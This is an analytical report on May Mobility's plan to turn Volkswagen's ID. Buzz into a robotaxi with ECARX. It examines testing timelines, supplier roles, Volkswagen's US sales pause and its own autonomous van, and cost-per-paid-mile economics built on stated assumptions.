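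May should be able to keep its planner and much of its experience of particular cities when it moves to the ID. Buzz. Mobileye, which makes the driving system for Volkswagen's own robotaxi, similarly uses the same core technology in four Volkswagen programmes, according to Blanco (2025) in *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs starting service next year*. The cameras, sensors and processor are similar, but the details vary between vehicles.

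In January 2025, May Mobility (2025) announced that its fifth vehicle platform would be an electric minibus from the Italian manufacturer Tecnobus. It expected the first minibuses to be ready for the road in the first half of 2026, 12 to 18 months later. This was only a target, but it suggests how long May thinks it takes to prepare a new vehicle. On that basis, a road test of the ID. Buzz in early 2027 is plausible if the engineers began well before the November announcement and the test van does not have to be the finished product.

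Testing would normally start on a closed course, where engineers can deliberately cut the power or block a sensor. Doing so on a public road would be reckless. Before May's planned shuttle service in Detroit, the vehicles began a safety assessment at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, according to the university's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023). May will need such tests for the ID. Buzz even if the Sienna has already passed them, because the backups are as much a part of the vehicle as of the software.

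Outsiders may learn little about the results. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists May among the companies that have published a voluntary safety self-assessment, but warns on its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page that a listing is not federal approval.

### What ECARX has agreed to supply

When the partnership began in May 2026, ECARX expected to supply most of the new hardware. ECARX (2026) called itself the "intended exclusive technology provider" and planned to design the central computer and a complete set of lidar, radar, cameras and IMUs. It expected to deliver "up to thousands" of vehicles with this equipment, in a project it valued at about US$750 million. Gasgoo's *ECARX Officially Announces Entry Into Robotaxi Market, Launching Pilot in 2027* put the number at more than 10,000. All of this depended on later contracts.

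The November reports describe a smaller engineering job, fitting May's own kit to the ID. Buzz. Monika mentions the computer and sensors only as part of the "original plan", which could mean that ECARX has lost that work. But Gasgoo presents the choice of van as progress under the May agreement, which covered the computer and sensors. Neither reports that the companies have cancelled the hardware supply.

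ECARX could still make parts of the kit, since a kit with May's name on it can contain another company's computer. The November reports are too incomplete to establish that ECARX's role has narrowed. But they show that engineering services are the only confirmed ECARX work on the van, so the hardware deal may no longer be in place.

The schedule also seems to have become less ambitious. In May, ECARX expected initial deployment in 2027 and a commercial scale-up in 2028. By November, the partners planned road tests in 2027 and the first production deliveries in 2028. The companies may just be using more careful language, but first deliveries come much earlier than a scale-up.

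A driving computer would be a big step for ECARX. Monika's *ECARX partners with May Mobility on Robotaxi platform deployment* describes the agreement as an expansion beyond the company's business in cockpit systems, the computers behind a car's screens and navigation. ECARX (2025) had already agreed to supply Volkswagen with such systems in Latin America. This is useful experience of building reliable electronics for a large carmaker, but a driving computer that freezes is much more dangerous than a frozen navigation screen.

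Ten days before the ID. Buzz announcement, ECARX disclosed a non-binding memorandum with the chip designer Arm to explore its next generation of computers. Monika (2026), in *ECARX, Arm to explore next-generation AI computing platforms*, reports that the work would include joint research and deciding what to make. Nothing links that project to May's van, and a product at such an early stage is unlikely to be ready for tests in early 2027.

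The first test vans will therefore probably carry equipment similar to what May already uses. If ECARX then supplied a new computer and sensors for the 2028 production vans, May would have to repeat much of its testing, because the neural networks may perform worse on the new sensors' data and the new computer may run the simulations at a different speed.

### An existing van, not a vehicle built from scratch

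The Next Web's *Geely-backed ECARX signs $750 million deal to build purpose-built robotaxis* (2026) described ECARX's agreement with May as a break with the practice of adding self-driving equipment to consumer vehicles. According to the article, the two companies were building vehicles "from the ground up", with the hardware installed at the factory, so May would no longer have to adapt its software to vehicles designed for human drivers.

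The choice of the ID. Buzz contradicts most of this. The van was on sale to the public years before the agreement, and Volkswagen designed it around a human driver. The description was doubtful even at the time, since ECARX announced that day that the partners had identified a "third-party vehicle platform". ECARX did not name the vehicle, so it is unclear whether it was the ID. Buzz.

The kit could still be installed on the production line, even though the ID. Buzz is an existing model. *Waymo und Toyota* (Troller, 2026) reports that Toyota will build and equip Waymo's next robotaxi, based on the existing bZ4X electric car, at its Takaoka plant in Japan. May and ECARX have not said where they will install their kit. If workers have to take finished vans apart, as they do with the Sienna, each van will need more labour and mistakes will be more likely. Across 10,000 vans, the extra labour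 and mistakes could make the conversion unaffordable.

Volkswagen has already paid for the ID. Buzz's design and crash tests, and mechanics can get ordinary spare parts for it. A vehicle built from scratch could have a better cabin and better places for sensors, but it would be very hard to finish by 2028.

### The ID. Buzz as a taxi

Stumpf agrees with May and ECARX that the van's roomy cabin and easy access suit it to carrying passengers and their luggage. WardsAuto reports that the van seats up to seven. A robotaxi may carry fewer, since Formacar reports that Volkswagen's self-driving version has only four passenger seats. May has not published a seating plan.

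The van's electric drive probably also appealed to May Mobility, although the reports do not give it as a reason for the choice. A large battery can run the computer, sensors and air conditioning while the van waits for a passenger, without idling an engine. The van also produces no exhaust, which may help in cities that restrict polluting vehicles.

The van's range is a weakness, which Stumpf calls "just so-so". The first version that Volkswagen sold in the United States had an official range of roughly 230 miles. Operators often keep a battery between 10% and 80% full, because charging slows when it is nearly full. That would leave about 160 miles between charges, before accounting for the self-driving equipment.

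The equipment could noticeably reduce the van's range. If it used 1.5 kilowatts, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would consume 18 kilowatt-hours in a 12-hour shift, about a fifth of the roughly 86 usable kilowatt-hours in the first US version's battery. Sensors on the roof would also increase air resistance. Volkswagen says a fast charge from 10% to 80% takes around half an hour under good conditions, but the van also has to drive to a charger and may have to wait for one. The Sienna, a hybrid, can refuel in minutes. Volkswagen may improve the battery before May's first production vans arrive in 2028.

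Wheelchair access may be a harder problem. May Mobility worked with BraunAbility, which adapts vehicles for disabled people, to develop an accessible Sienna (May Mobility, 2022), and describes fitting ramps that meet the standards of the Americans with Disabilities Act. Converters commonly lower a minivan's floor to make room for a wheelchair and shorten the ramp. That is difficult in the ID. Buzz because its battery is under the floor. At a slope of one in six, a floor 45 centimetres above the pavement needs a ramp about 2.7 metres long, compared with 1.5 metres for a floor at 25 centimetres.

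A driverless van also has no staff on board to deploy the ramp or secure a wheelchair. May Mobility would need equipment that passengers can use themselves, or staff who meet the van at each stop. Neither May nor ECARX has announced an accessible version of the ID. Buzz, so May's fleet partners may have to keep some adapted Siennas in service.

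## Volkswagen's supply of the ID. Buzz and its own robotaxis

Volkswagen has built the ID. Buzz at its commercial-vehicle plant in Hanover, Germany, since May 2022. The same plant makes the ID. Buzz AD, the self-driving version that Volkswagen offers to transport operators, so May Mobility would depend on a competitor's factory. The ordinary van is also on a long pause in the United States, where May Mobility plans to start road tests.

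### The pause in US sales

The van reached American showrooms in November 2024 and sold slowly. Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s ID. Buzz Comeback Slips To 2028* (2026) reports US sales of 6,140 in 2025 and 2,481 in the first half of 2026, and attributes the slow sales to a high price, a short range and few versions. The 2025 model started at roughly $60,000, and buyers have since lost the federal tax credit for electric vehicles. St-Pierre's *Le retour du Volkswagen ID. Buzz repoussé à l’année-modèle 2028* (2026) reports that Canadians bought only 700 to 800 in nearly two years.

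Volkswagen has postponed the van's return twice. In December 2025 it told US dealers that there would be no 2026 model. In May 2026 it announced an updated 2027 model, due that autumn. On 24 September it told dealers that there would be no 2027 model either, and that the van would return in the first half of 2027 as a 2028 model. So the vans that Americans bought in early 2026 were presumably 2025 models still in stock.

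These dates explain why some reports list the van among Volkswagen's 2027 models while others have it delayed to 2028. Johnson described the 2027 version on 10 September, two weeks before Volkswagen dropped it, so the article was correct at the time. American model years run ahead of the calendar, so a "2028" van can go on sale early in 2027. As things stand, there will be no 2027 model, but the van should return during calendar year 2027 as a 2028 model.

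Carscoops reports that the features announced for the 2027 van carry over to the 2028 one, so the 2028 van will probably have the newer driver-assistance system. It also gets updated software and a digital key, and can power outside equipment from its battery. Volkswagen has not given the van's price or explained the latest delay.

The pause is awkward for May because its road tests are due to start in early 2027, possibly before the updated van reaches the United States. May could begin with 2025 vans, or with European ones, which already have some of the updates, but it might then have to repeat some tests on the 2028 model, which has new software. If Volkswagen keeps to its schedule, May will have at least six months with the updated van before its first production deliveries. Another delay of a year could leave it with almost no time.

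Volkswagen's wider electric business in the United States is also shrinking. The group delivered 5,100 electric vehicles there in the third quarter of 2026, down 86% from 37,400 a year earlier (Rufiange, 2026, *Volkswagen : des ventes électriques diamétralement opposées en lEurope et aux États-Unis*). That drop somewhat exaggerates the trend, because many Americans had hurried to buy before the tax credit ended in September 2025. Even so, a carmaker selling so few electric vehicles there has less reason to spend money adapting one for that market.

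Import tariffs add to the problem, since Volkswagen ships the vans from Germany. Carscoops and St-Pierre suggest that tariffs may be influencing Volkswagen's decisions, though neither gives a rate. Every ten percentage points of tariff would add $5,000 to the cost of a van with a customs value of $50,000. May's fleet partners would probably pay much of that cost on vans for American cities. They would avoid it on vans for cities in the European Union, which is one reason a worldwide fleet might grow faster outside the United States.

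### Whether Volkswagen can build enough vans

May would need an average of about 2,500 to 3,300 vans a year from 2028, depending on when in 2031 its deadline falls. Its fleet partners would be large customers by US standards, since that is between two-fifths and just over half of the ID. Buzz's total US sales in 2025.

May's vans would matter less to the factory, which mainly supplies Europe. Recent accounts of the van's sales do not give the Hanover plant's total yearly output, so an exact comparison isn't possible. If the plant made 30,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, May would take roughly a tenth. A factory can usually meet a tenth more demand, particularly when one of its export markets has almost stopped buying.

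Capacity is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Timing matters more, because a carmaker has to order batteries, seats and electronics well in advance. Volkswagen could build the vans fairly easily if May's partners ordered them a year or more ahead. It would find it much harder to supply thousands at short notice after a new city approved the service.

### The second-generation van

Volkswagen is already working on a replacement for the ID. Buzz. Thomas Schäfer, head of the Volkswagen brand, confirmed this to Auto Express at the Paris Motor Show in October 2026, according to Hyde in *Slow sales won't stop VW building a new ID. Buzz*. Pappas (2026) reports in *VW Knows What's Wrong With The ID Buzz* that Schäfer admitted the current van is "on the wrong cost base" and that its price makes it hard to sell in volume.

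The new van will use the Scalable Systems Platform (SSP), a set of shared parts that Volkswagen plans to use in many of its future electric cars. Cheaper lithium iron phosphate batteries could help lower the price, and the platform should also provide longer range and faster charging. Both would suit a robotaxi because it can't carry paying passengers while charging.

The price and launch date of the new ID. Buzz are unknown. St-Pierre (2026) notes in *Volkswagen confirme une ID. Buzz de deuxième génération, plus abordable* that Volkswagen gave no timetable, and Loupia (2026) reports in *L'ID. Buzz aura droit à une deuxième génération* that the platform is running late. Pappas expects the platform to appear first in a different model, the ID. Touareg, before the end of the decade. The van could therefore arrive around 2030, or well after May's 2031 deadline.

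If the new van arrived around 2030, Volkswagen would stop making the model May had spent years adapting just as May's yearly deliveries were presumably near their highest. The new van would have different electronics and probably a different body, so May would have to adapt its kit again. May could avoid this by buying a large stock of the current model before production ended, but its partners would then pay more for a vehicle with a shorter range than the new one.

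A late arrival would be easier to manage because May could use one vehicle for the whole plan, although its partners would have to do without the cheaper van. If May has an agreement with Volkswagen, it may know whether a late arrival is more likely. Otherwise, it is planning around a product cycle whose timing it doesn't know and can't control.

### The ID. Buzz AD

Volkswagen has been developing a self-driving version of the van since 2021. In March 2024 it chose the Israeli company Mobileye to provide the software, digital maps and some of the hardware. Mobileye (2024) describes a system with 13 cameras, nine lidars, five radars and two independent computers. Each kind of sensor can cover the full 360 degrees around the van.

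MOIA, Volkswagen's self-driving subsidiary, presented the production version in June 2025. It has a longer wheelbase and a higher roof than the standard van. MOIA (2025) sells it as a "turnkey" package that includes software for managing the fleet and assisting passengers, along with training and support. A city transport company could therefore buy a robotaxi service without any self-driving expertise. May's fleet partners would get something similar, but from several companies, with May responsible for the driving.

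Roberts (2026) visited the Hanover plant and reports in *Everything we know about the Volkswagen ID.Buzz Autonomous Driving* that the long wheelbase leaves room for a bigger battery and an underfloor water tank. The tank supplies jets that clean the cameras and other sensors. A robotaxi would earn little in winter if it had to return to its depot whenever mud covered a lens.

Volkswagen makes the AD on the same line as the ordinary van. In an extra stage, workers add the roof module with its sensors and put a computer on the front passenger side, then calibrate the sensors and start up the whole system. MOIA's *Europe’s first industrially produced roboshuttle with Mobileye technology enters pre-series production* (2026) announced the first pre-series vans, which a carmaker builds to test the vehicle and the production process before full production. MOIA planned to make about 500 during 2026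 for projects in Europe and the United States.

Full production is due in 2027. In 2024 Volkswagen aimed to have the van ready for transport services from 2026, and in June 2025 the group's chief executive, Oliver Blume, still promised large-scale deployment beginning in 2026. Passengers rode in the vans in 2026, but only in a small pilot. The 2027 date had not changed by September 2026, when Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* reported on a concept version with parcel lockers instead of seats.

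Estimates of how many robotaxis Volkswagen will build vary widely. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had approved production of at least 10,000 because it saw an opportunity in Europe, where Waymo and Tesla had no robotaxis. Roberts writes that 100,000 will be on the road by 2033 but gives no source for the number. To reach it, Volkswagen would have to build an average of about 14,000 a year from 2027, more than twice the ordinary van's US sales in 2025. The lower number is easier to believe, since MOIA planned only 500 for 2026.

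Volkswagen expects the AD to take about six years from the start of development to full production, even though it designed the base vehicle, owns the factory and bought the driving system from an established supplier. May wants its first production vans roughly two years after announcing its choice of vehicle. It has some advantages. Its software already drives another vehicle, and Volkswagen has now worked out how to install self-driving equipment in the ID. Buzz, although this helps May only if Volkswagen shares its solutions.

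### Hamburg, Los Angeles and Orlando

MOIA's most advanced service is in Hamburg. In July 2026 it began offering free rides to residents who had registered in advance, according to *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (Popa, 2026). It started with up to five vans, each with a safety operator, and planned to expand to ten. Passengers going the same way may share a van, and they get on and off at set points instead of at the door. The service covered about four square miles, and MOIA intended to expand this gradually to 14.

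Several thousand people joined the waiting list, which shows interest in the service. But because rides are free, the trial cannot show how many of them would pay, and ten vans with safety operators are far from a commercial fleet. MOIA was not known to have removed the operators by early December 2026. It also has test vehicles in north-west Berlin, in a project with the city's transport company BVG that is described in MOIA's *Here We Go! Autonomous Shuttles for Berlin* (2025).

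Volkswagen's largest American robotaxi project is with Uber. MOIA's *Volkswagen and Uber launch long-term strategic partnership* (2025) announced a fleet of "thousands" of vans in several US markets over ten years, starting in Los Angeles. Testing was to begin in late 2025 and passenger rides in 2026, with human operators on board at first. The companies have since started testing there. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *MOIA America and Uber begin testing autonomous ID. Buzz robo-taxis* describes a pilot of ten vans that should grow to more than 100, with a launch planned by late 2026 and driverless rides in more cities after 2027.

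On 13 November 2026, Stumpf described the Los Angeles vans as still in testing. By early December, Volkswagen and Uber had less than a month left to meet their target, and there was no public sign that passengers could book the vans. A delay of a few weeks would be weak evidence of a problem with the technology. A longer delay would be a bad sign for May too, because it would suggest that even the van's manufacturer finds it hard to get it into service on American streets.

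MOIA's other American partner is Beep, which runs self-driving shuttles for cities and campuses. In April 2026 the two companies announced plans for up to 5,000 vans over the next decade, mainly for public transport. MOIA America (2026) said testing had begun in Lake Nona, a community in Orlando, Florida, and that passenger rides would follow later in the year, again with operators on board. As in Los Angeles, there was no public sign by early December that rides had started.

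The figure of 5,000 is a maximum. The announcement does not mention a firm order, and an even spread over ten years would mean only 500 vans a year. Volkswagen's American plans therefore share some weaknesses with May's, with large totals and distant deadlines. But Volkswagen already has self-driving ID. Buzz vans on public roads in several cities, while May has yet to begin its own road tests.

### The Nvidia version

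In October 2026, at a conference in Berlin held by the chip company Nvidia, Volkswagen showed an ID. Buzz AD with a different system, Hyperion, which is Nvidia's standard set of computers and sensors for self-driving vehicles. Potter explains in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that carmakers can combine Hyperion with Nvidia's driving software or their own.

The exhibit is more relevant to May than to the public. 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), a Chinese report on the conference, says that the van is meant to support different self-driving systems. Salisbury (2026), in *Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles showcases the autonomous ID. Buzz*, reports that Volkswagen presented the van as a "flexible" platform and offered to help integrate the technology and test the vehicle, which are services an outside developer would want.

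This was a change of approach, because MOIA's package for operators includes Mobileye's driving system, and its "autonomous-ready" van is set up for that software. A developer like May needs a van with the backup brakes, backup steering and control interface but without another company's driving software. The Berlin exhibit was the clearest sign so far that Volkswagen is willing to sell one.

Volkswagen seems to be looking for developers who want the van, but it is not clear that they can order it today. The exhibit was stationary, and Volkswagen did not announce a price, delivery date or customer with it. Potter points out that none of the European projects at the conference was yet a full commercial service.

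Hyperion would also create a problem for May because it comes with its own computer and sensors, while May has its own driving kit and an agreement for ECARX to develop its next computer. May would have to adapt its software to Nvidia's hardware or persuade Volkswagen to supply the van without that hardware. The second option would be better for ECARX but might cost more if Volkswagen had to make another version of the van for one customer.

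### Which van May will receive

Public evidence does not show whether May will get an autonomy-ready van or the standard retail model. Monika says ECARX will fit May's kit and adapt the vehicle, but does not say what state the vehicle will be in when it arrives. Neither May nor ECARX has publicly named the ID. Buzz AD as the basis for the project.

The wording points slightly towards the ordinary van. An "autonomous-ready" van from Volkswagen, with backup systems and a control interface already built in, would need less adaptation. May would have had good reason to publicize that, because it would have made the 2028 date much more convincing to investors, especially when the company was about to go public.

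There is also some evidence for the other possibility. When ECARX announced the partnership in May 2026, it said the two companies would "jointly select and define" the base vehicle. A van already on sale would not need defining, so the phrase suggests they wanted changes. May Mobility also announced its choice only three weeks after Volkswagen showed its flexible platform in Berlin. The timing may be a coincidence, since a company would normally spend months choosing a vehicle.

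The companies could also use both types of van. May might start its 2027 tests with ordinary vans, which are easy to obtain, and switch to an autonomy-ready version for the 2028 deliveries. This would get the software onto the road sooner, but emergency braking and steering tests on the ordinary vans would provide little evidence of how the autonomy-ready version would perform.

The difference should become obvious once testing starts. A van with Volkswagen's backup systems could, in principle, operate without a safety operator as soon as May's software was ready and the rules allowed it. With an ordinary van, May and ECARX would first have to add and test their own backups, which could easily delay them past the 2028 target.

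### Competition for vans and passengers

May and MOIA would not compete much for vans at first. Volkswagen's own plans amount to hundreds or perhaps a few thousand vans a year, and weak sales in the United States should leave room on the production line. If May takes ordinary vans, they will skip the stage where workers install Volkswagen's self-driving equipment, which is probably the slowest part of making an ID. Buzz AD.

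An autonomy-ready van would put May in a weaker position. Special brakes and steering parts are harder to obtain in large numbers than doors and seats, and if they ran short, Volkswagen would have an incentive to supply MOIA first. Volkswagen could also charge May more or give May technical information late. A contract that guaranteed quantities and delivery dates would protect May against some of this.

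Competition on Uber will probably be more serious. Uber has agreements with both May and Volkswagen, and NVIDIA (2026) says that robotaxis using its system will join Uber in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027, and in 28 markets by 2028. Lyft and Grab, which May also counts as partners, are working with Nvidia's system. A place on Uber's app is therefore fairly easy to get, but it does not guarantee passengers.

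If both companies operated in the same city, a passenger ordering a ride might get the same model of van from either. The rides would feel much the same, so Uber would have little reason to prefer one company except for cost, reliability and waiting times. Volkswagen could have lower costs because it buys its own vans at the factory price. May could have lower costs if its software needs less preparation for each new city, as the company claims. The two may not compete in the same city for some years, since May's first Uber city was Arlington and Volkswagen's is Los Angeles.

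Stumpf is more optimistic and calls May's plan a "silent win" for people who want the ID. Buzz to survive. The plan could help the van survive, since an extra 2,500 sales a year would replace a large share of the American buyers Volkswagen has lost, and fleets care less than families about styling such as two-tone paint. Steady orders would also help Volkswagen spread the cost of the factory and of certifying the van for the US market.

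But the effect on the model's future would probably be modest, and Volkswagen could do without May's orders more easily than May could do without the van. Volkswagen confirmed the second generation a month before May announced its plan, so it had already decided to continue without May's orders. Schäfer's complaint was also about what the van costs to make. May wants a much cheaper robotaxi, and selling several thousand vans at a low price would not help Volkswagen if it made little or no profit on each. Volkswagen has more to gain from MOIA, which would also bring in money from software and services.

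## What the vehicles will cost, who will own them and whose work they change

The ID. Buzz robotaxi has no published price. The best guide is May Mobility's target of cutting the all-in cost by at least half compared with its current vehicle, presumably the Toyota Sienna. The price matters most to May's fleet partners, who are supposed to buy the vans and earn the money back from fares.

### The target of halving the cost

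In May 2026 ECARX announced that it and May Mobility were aiming to cut the cost by at least 50% by 2028. May Mobility's November announcement gave the target without a deadline or a calculation, as EconoTimes points out. The missing date could just be looser wording, but May Mobility had good reason to drop it, because the first production vans are due in 2028 and the first vehicles in a new programme usually cost more than later ones. To meet the original deadline, the company would have to halve the cost almost from the start.

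Accounts also differ on which cost would halve. The Next Web described a 50% cut in the cost of each vehicle's self-driving hardware, compared with industry benchmarks. That target would be easier to meet because it excludes the van itself. ECARX's release, published the same day, refers to the all-in cost of May's vehicles, so The Next Web's version is probably a mistake.

The ID. Buzz makes the target harder to meet because its American starting price was about $60,000, while an ordinary Sienna starts at around $40,000. May has not released its costs, but suppose, as an invented example, that its current vehicle costs $200,000, with $40,000 for the minivan and $160,000 for the driving kit and its installation. Halving the total to $100,000 would leave $40,000 for the kit and installation after buying the ID. Buzz, down from $160,000.

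If May's current vehicle costs only $150,000, the target is close to impossible. The new total would be $75,000, which leaves $15,000 after the price of the van for a full set of sensors, a computer and the labour to install them. So either May's current vehicles cost much more than $150,000, or it expects a large discount on the van, or its "all-in" figure includes other costs that are easier to cut, possibly the labour of stripping and rebuilding each Sienna.

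Nobody outside the companies can check the target without a starting figure. May could publish one without revealing much about its technology, and buyers will presumably insist on seeing it.

### What ECARX and Charlton would contribute

ECARX can probably buy electronics more cheaply than May. It shipped about 721,000 sets of products in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *ECARX Technology Q3 revenue reaches $241 million, up 10% year over year* (2026), and suppliers give better prices to a customer of that size. The advantage is smaller for parts that only a robotaxi needs. A computer designed for Level 4 driving would sell in the thousands, so the design cost per computer would be higher.

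May could also save on lidar, since the Sienna carried five units. ECARX is developing a lidar called ORCA with the manufacturer TPK. Mass production is due to start in 2028 at a TPK factory in Thailand, according to *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), a record of ECARX's August call with investors. ECARX hopes to sell ORCA to carmakers and robotaxi operators but has not said that May's vans will use it. A sensor that enters production in 2028 would also arrive very late for vans due that year.

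The rising price of computer memory makes the target harder to reach. On its first-quarter earnings call, ECARX (2026) reported that the cost of DDR, the working memory in its computers, had risen by more than 300% since September 2025. In August its chief executive, Ziyu Shen, told an analyst that customers were paying most of the increase. May's software runs neural networks and hundreds of simulations at once, so its computer is likely to need a lot of memory. Prices may fall again before 2028.

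Gasgoo reports that Charlton Intelligence.ai is working with ECARX on the supply chain, but Charlton's exact role is still unclear. None of the November reports mentions any previous work by Charlton. The company will presumably charge a fee, so it has to save May more than that. Its involvement doesn't make the target more convincing, because too little public information about it is available.

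### The US$750 million estimate

When ECARX announced the partnership, it estimated the project's value at about US$750 million "over its entire duration", without giving the duration. That is about US$75,000 for each of the 10,000 vans, but this figure is not the price of a van.

The first problem in working out the cost per van is that ECARX's release gave the quantity only as "up to thousands". The target of 10,000 ID. Buzz vans came six months later. ECARX's estimate works out at $150,000 per vehicle if the company had 5,000 in mind, or $250,000 if it had 3,000 in mind.

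It is also unclear whether the $75,000 per vehicle includes the van itself. It might, because the release describes ECARX delivering "autonomy-enabled vehicles". In that case, an ID. Buzz at list price would account for $60,000 of it. If the estimate covers only the computer and sensors, a buyer would pay about $135,000 including the van. Some of the $750 million may also be a one-off engineering charge that does not grow with the number of vans. ECARX was estimating its own revenue, so May's costs and profit would be extra.

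The companies had signed only the framework, and the value was still open to negotiation, although The Next Web called the agreement a signed deal worth about $750 million. That estimate may be high, since a supplier has little reason to announce a low one.

The project would be worth most of a year's sales to ECARX, which expected revenue of $1.0 billion to $1.1 billion in 2026. It would also be an unusual kind of sale for the company, which took in $196 million for about 550,000 units in the second quarter, or roughly $360 each. At $75,000, one of May's vans would bring in as much as about 210 of those units.

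ECARX has had several chances to give a firmer estimate. On the day of the announcement, a Deutsche Bank analyst asked where the vehicles would operate and which platform ECARX would supply. Peter Cirino, the chief operating officer, answered neither question and promised more detail at May Mobility's analyst event the next day in Arlington, Texas. In August, the executives' prepared remarks covered Volkswagen, lidar and an acquisition worth about $266 million, but not May Mobility. Gasgoo's summary of the third-quarter results, which ECARX released eight days before the ID. Buzz announcement, does not mention the project either.

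This omission is only weak evidence of trouble, because quarterly results mostly cover past sales and ECARX was never going to deliver robotaxis in 2026. Still, the company would have a strong reason to tell shareholders about a confirmed order worth most of a year's revenue. The November reports on the van give no new value, so the estimate from May is still the only one. It predates the apparent change in ECARX's role from supplying hardware to fitting May Mobility's kit.

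### Who buys the vans and who gets the fare

Under May's plan, as Axios described it in September 2026, fleet partners pay for the vans, depots and maintenance, May supplies the driving system, and ride-hailing platforms bring the passengers.

The plan depends on other companies buying the vans, which is a fairly new way of working for May. As recently as 2025 it owned its fleet of Siennas, according to techyes' *Uber may mobility autonomous ridehail partnership*, a repost of a news report. May therefore has more experience running its own vans than persuading other companies to buy them.

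Olson used to be sceptical of robotaxis as a business. In an interview with Tech Brew (2024) he called running robotaxis "a really hard business", with modest revenues because a robotaxi competes with individual Uber drivers. He also said launching a service was extremely expensive because a company needs many vehicles from the start. With only a few cars in a city, passengers wait too long and stop using the app.

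Putting the vans on Uber solves much of the launch problem, because Uber can send a human driver when no van is nearby. A fleet of 20 vans can therefore be useful from the first day. But it doesn't address Olson's other objection, that the vans have to compete with human drivers on price, which they now do inside the same app.

Uber is also in a strong bargaining position. S&P Global (2026) describes it as the "distribution layer" for robotaxis, meaning that passengers book through it whatever the brand. Uber sold its self-driving division in December 2020 and now has agreements with more than 25 companies, so it can easily replace a partner that asks for a larger share of the fare. May's fleet partners have much less bargaining power once they have bought vans that only May's software can drive.

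The one real advantage of the three-way split is that each company does what it is good at. Waymo, which is much larger, works in a partly similar way. The Axios newsletter *Future of Mobility* reported in April 2026 that Waymo buys its cars from manufacturers and mostly leaves cleaning and maintenance to fleet partners. But Waymo pays for the cars itself, and it had just raised $16 billion.

### What a paid mile costs

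Whether the fares can support all these companies depends on the cost of a paid mile, which is a mile with a passenger on board. A simple formula is:

cost per paid mile = (V ÷ (L × M) + F + E + U + R) ÷ S

V is the price of the van with its kit, L is its life in years and M is the number of miles it drives each year. F is May's fee for the driving system, E is energy, U is upkeep and R is remote help, all per mile driven. S is the share of miles with a paying passenger. On the other miles, the van drives empty to a pick-up or a charger.

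None of May's own figures for these inputs is public, so most of the values here are assumptions:

- The van and kit cost $100,000, which would meet the target if May's current vehicle costs $200,000. The van drives 50,000 miles a year for five years and is then worth nothing. That comes to 40 cents a mile.
- May charges 50 cents a mile. This is the least certain input, because neither May nor its partners have disclosed a fee.
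- The van uses half a kilowatt-hour per mile, including its computer and sensors, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 10 cents a mile.
- Insurance, repairs, cleaning and depot space cost $25,000 a year, or 50 cents a mile.
- One remote assistant, at $35 an hour, covers ten vans that each work 12 hours a day. That adds about 30 cents a mile.
- Passengers are on board for 60% of the miles.

The van therefore costs $1.80 for every mile it drives, and $1.80 ÷ 0.6 = $3.00 for every mile that earns a fare. Changing one input at a time gives an idea of what matters most:

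| Change | Cost per paid mile |
|---|---|
| None | $3.00 |
| May misses its target and the van costs $200,000 | $3.67 |
| The van lasts seven years | $2.81 |
| May charges 25 cents a mile | $2.58 |
| The price of electricity doubles | $3.17 |
| One remote assistant covers 20 vans | $2.75 |
| Passengers are on board for 75% of miles | $2.40 |
| Passengers are on board for 50% of miles | $3.60 |
| A safety operator rides in the van at $25 an hour | $6.65 |

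The safety operator affects the cost of a paid mile more than anything else. Employing one more than doubles that cost, while halving the price of the van lowers it by less than a fifth. A fleet partner would therefore do much better with an expensive van that needs no operator than with a cheap one that does. May emphasizes the cost target in its plan but has set no date for removing the operators from the ID. Buzz.

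Empty miles are the next factor in cost. Raising the share of paid miles from 60% to 75% saves almost as much as halving the price of the van, and it requires no new hardware. It does require many nearby passengers and good dispatching, both of which the platform controls. The price of electricity has little effect on cost.

A sample fare shows how the revenue from a ride is used up. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* estimates that Waymo was earning revenue at a rate of $355 million a year in February 2026, from about 500,000 paid rides a week. That is roughly $13.65 a ride. Suppose a passenger pays this for a ride in one of May's vans. If we assume that the trip is four miles long and the platform keeps 20%, or $2.73, then $10.92 is left.

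If 60% of its miles are paid, the van drives about 6.7 miles to complete the four-mile trip. After May's $3.33 fee and $2.00 for remote help, the fleet partner has $5.59 left. But the partner spends $6.67 on the trip: $2.67 for the van, $3.33 for upkeep and 67 cents for electricity. It therefore loses $1.08, and would lose $3.75 if the van had cost $200,000.

In this example, meeting the cost target reduces the loss but does not remove it. The partner would break even if passengers were on board for 66% of miles or if May lowered its fee by about a third, both of which are possible. These figures leave out interest, though. An 8% loan paid off steadily over five years would add about 13 cents to the cost of each paid mile.

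Other reasonable assumptions would give a profit. Fares vary widely between cities, and a van that carries a group or two separate passengers might earn more than an ordinary car. Waymo's average may also be a poor guide to what a less familiar service can charge. The margin is probably thin, so small changes in May's fee or the platform's share would determine whether anyone wants to own the vans.

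### Who might pay for 10,000 vans

At $100,000 each, 10,000 vans would cost $1 billion. May could not pay for them from the money it has raised so far, which is about a third of that amount, and much of it has presumably been spent on developing the software. Estimates of the total raised differ. The Next Web put it at about $300 million in May 2026, including a $105 million round led by NTT, while techyes gives more than $383 million over nine rounds. techyes is the weaker source, but its figure is more plausible because Tech Brew was already reporting more than $300 million in January 2024, and the encyclopedia article *May Mobility* mentions a later investment by Grab, in October 2025.

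The planned stock market listing would bring in more money, but probably far less than $1 billion for vans. The merger's $1.4 billion figure is mainly a valuation of the business. Shareholders in a blank-check company can also ask for their money back before the merger, so May won't know how much cash it will get until shortly before the deal closes. It needs that cash for engineering, testing and staff.

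Car rental companies are the most natural buyers because they already know how to finance, store, clean and resell large fleets. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) called them "ideal fleet management partners" in its July issue, which featured an interview with Hertz chief executive Gil West about the company's hopes of becoming the backbone of the robotaxi business. But managing vehicles is less risky than owning them, and Hertz could manage fleets for several robotaxi companies without owning many of the vehicles.

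The same issue reports that infrastructure investors, who put money into long-lived assets such as toll roads and power lines, are interested in robotaxi depots. A depot is a safer investment than a van because the land keeps its value and another robotaxi company can move in if the first one fails.

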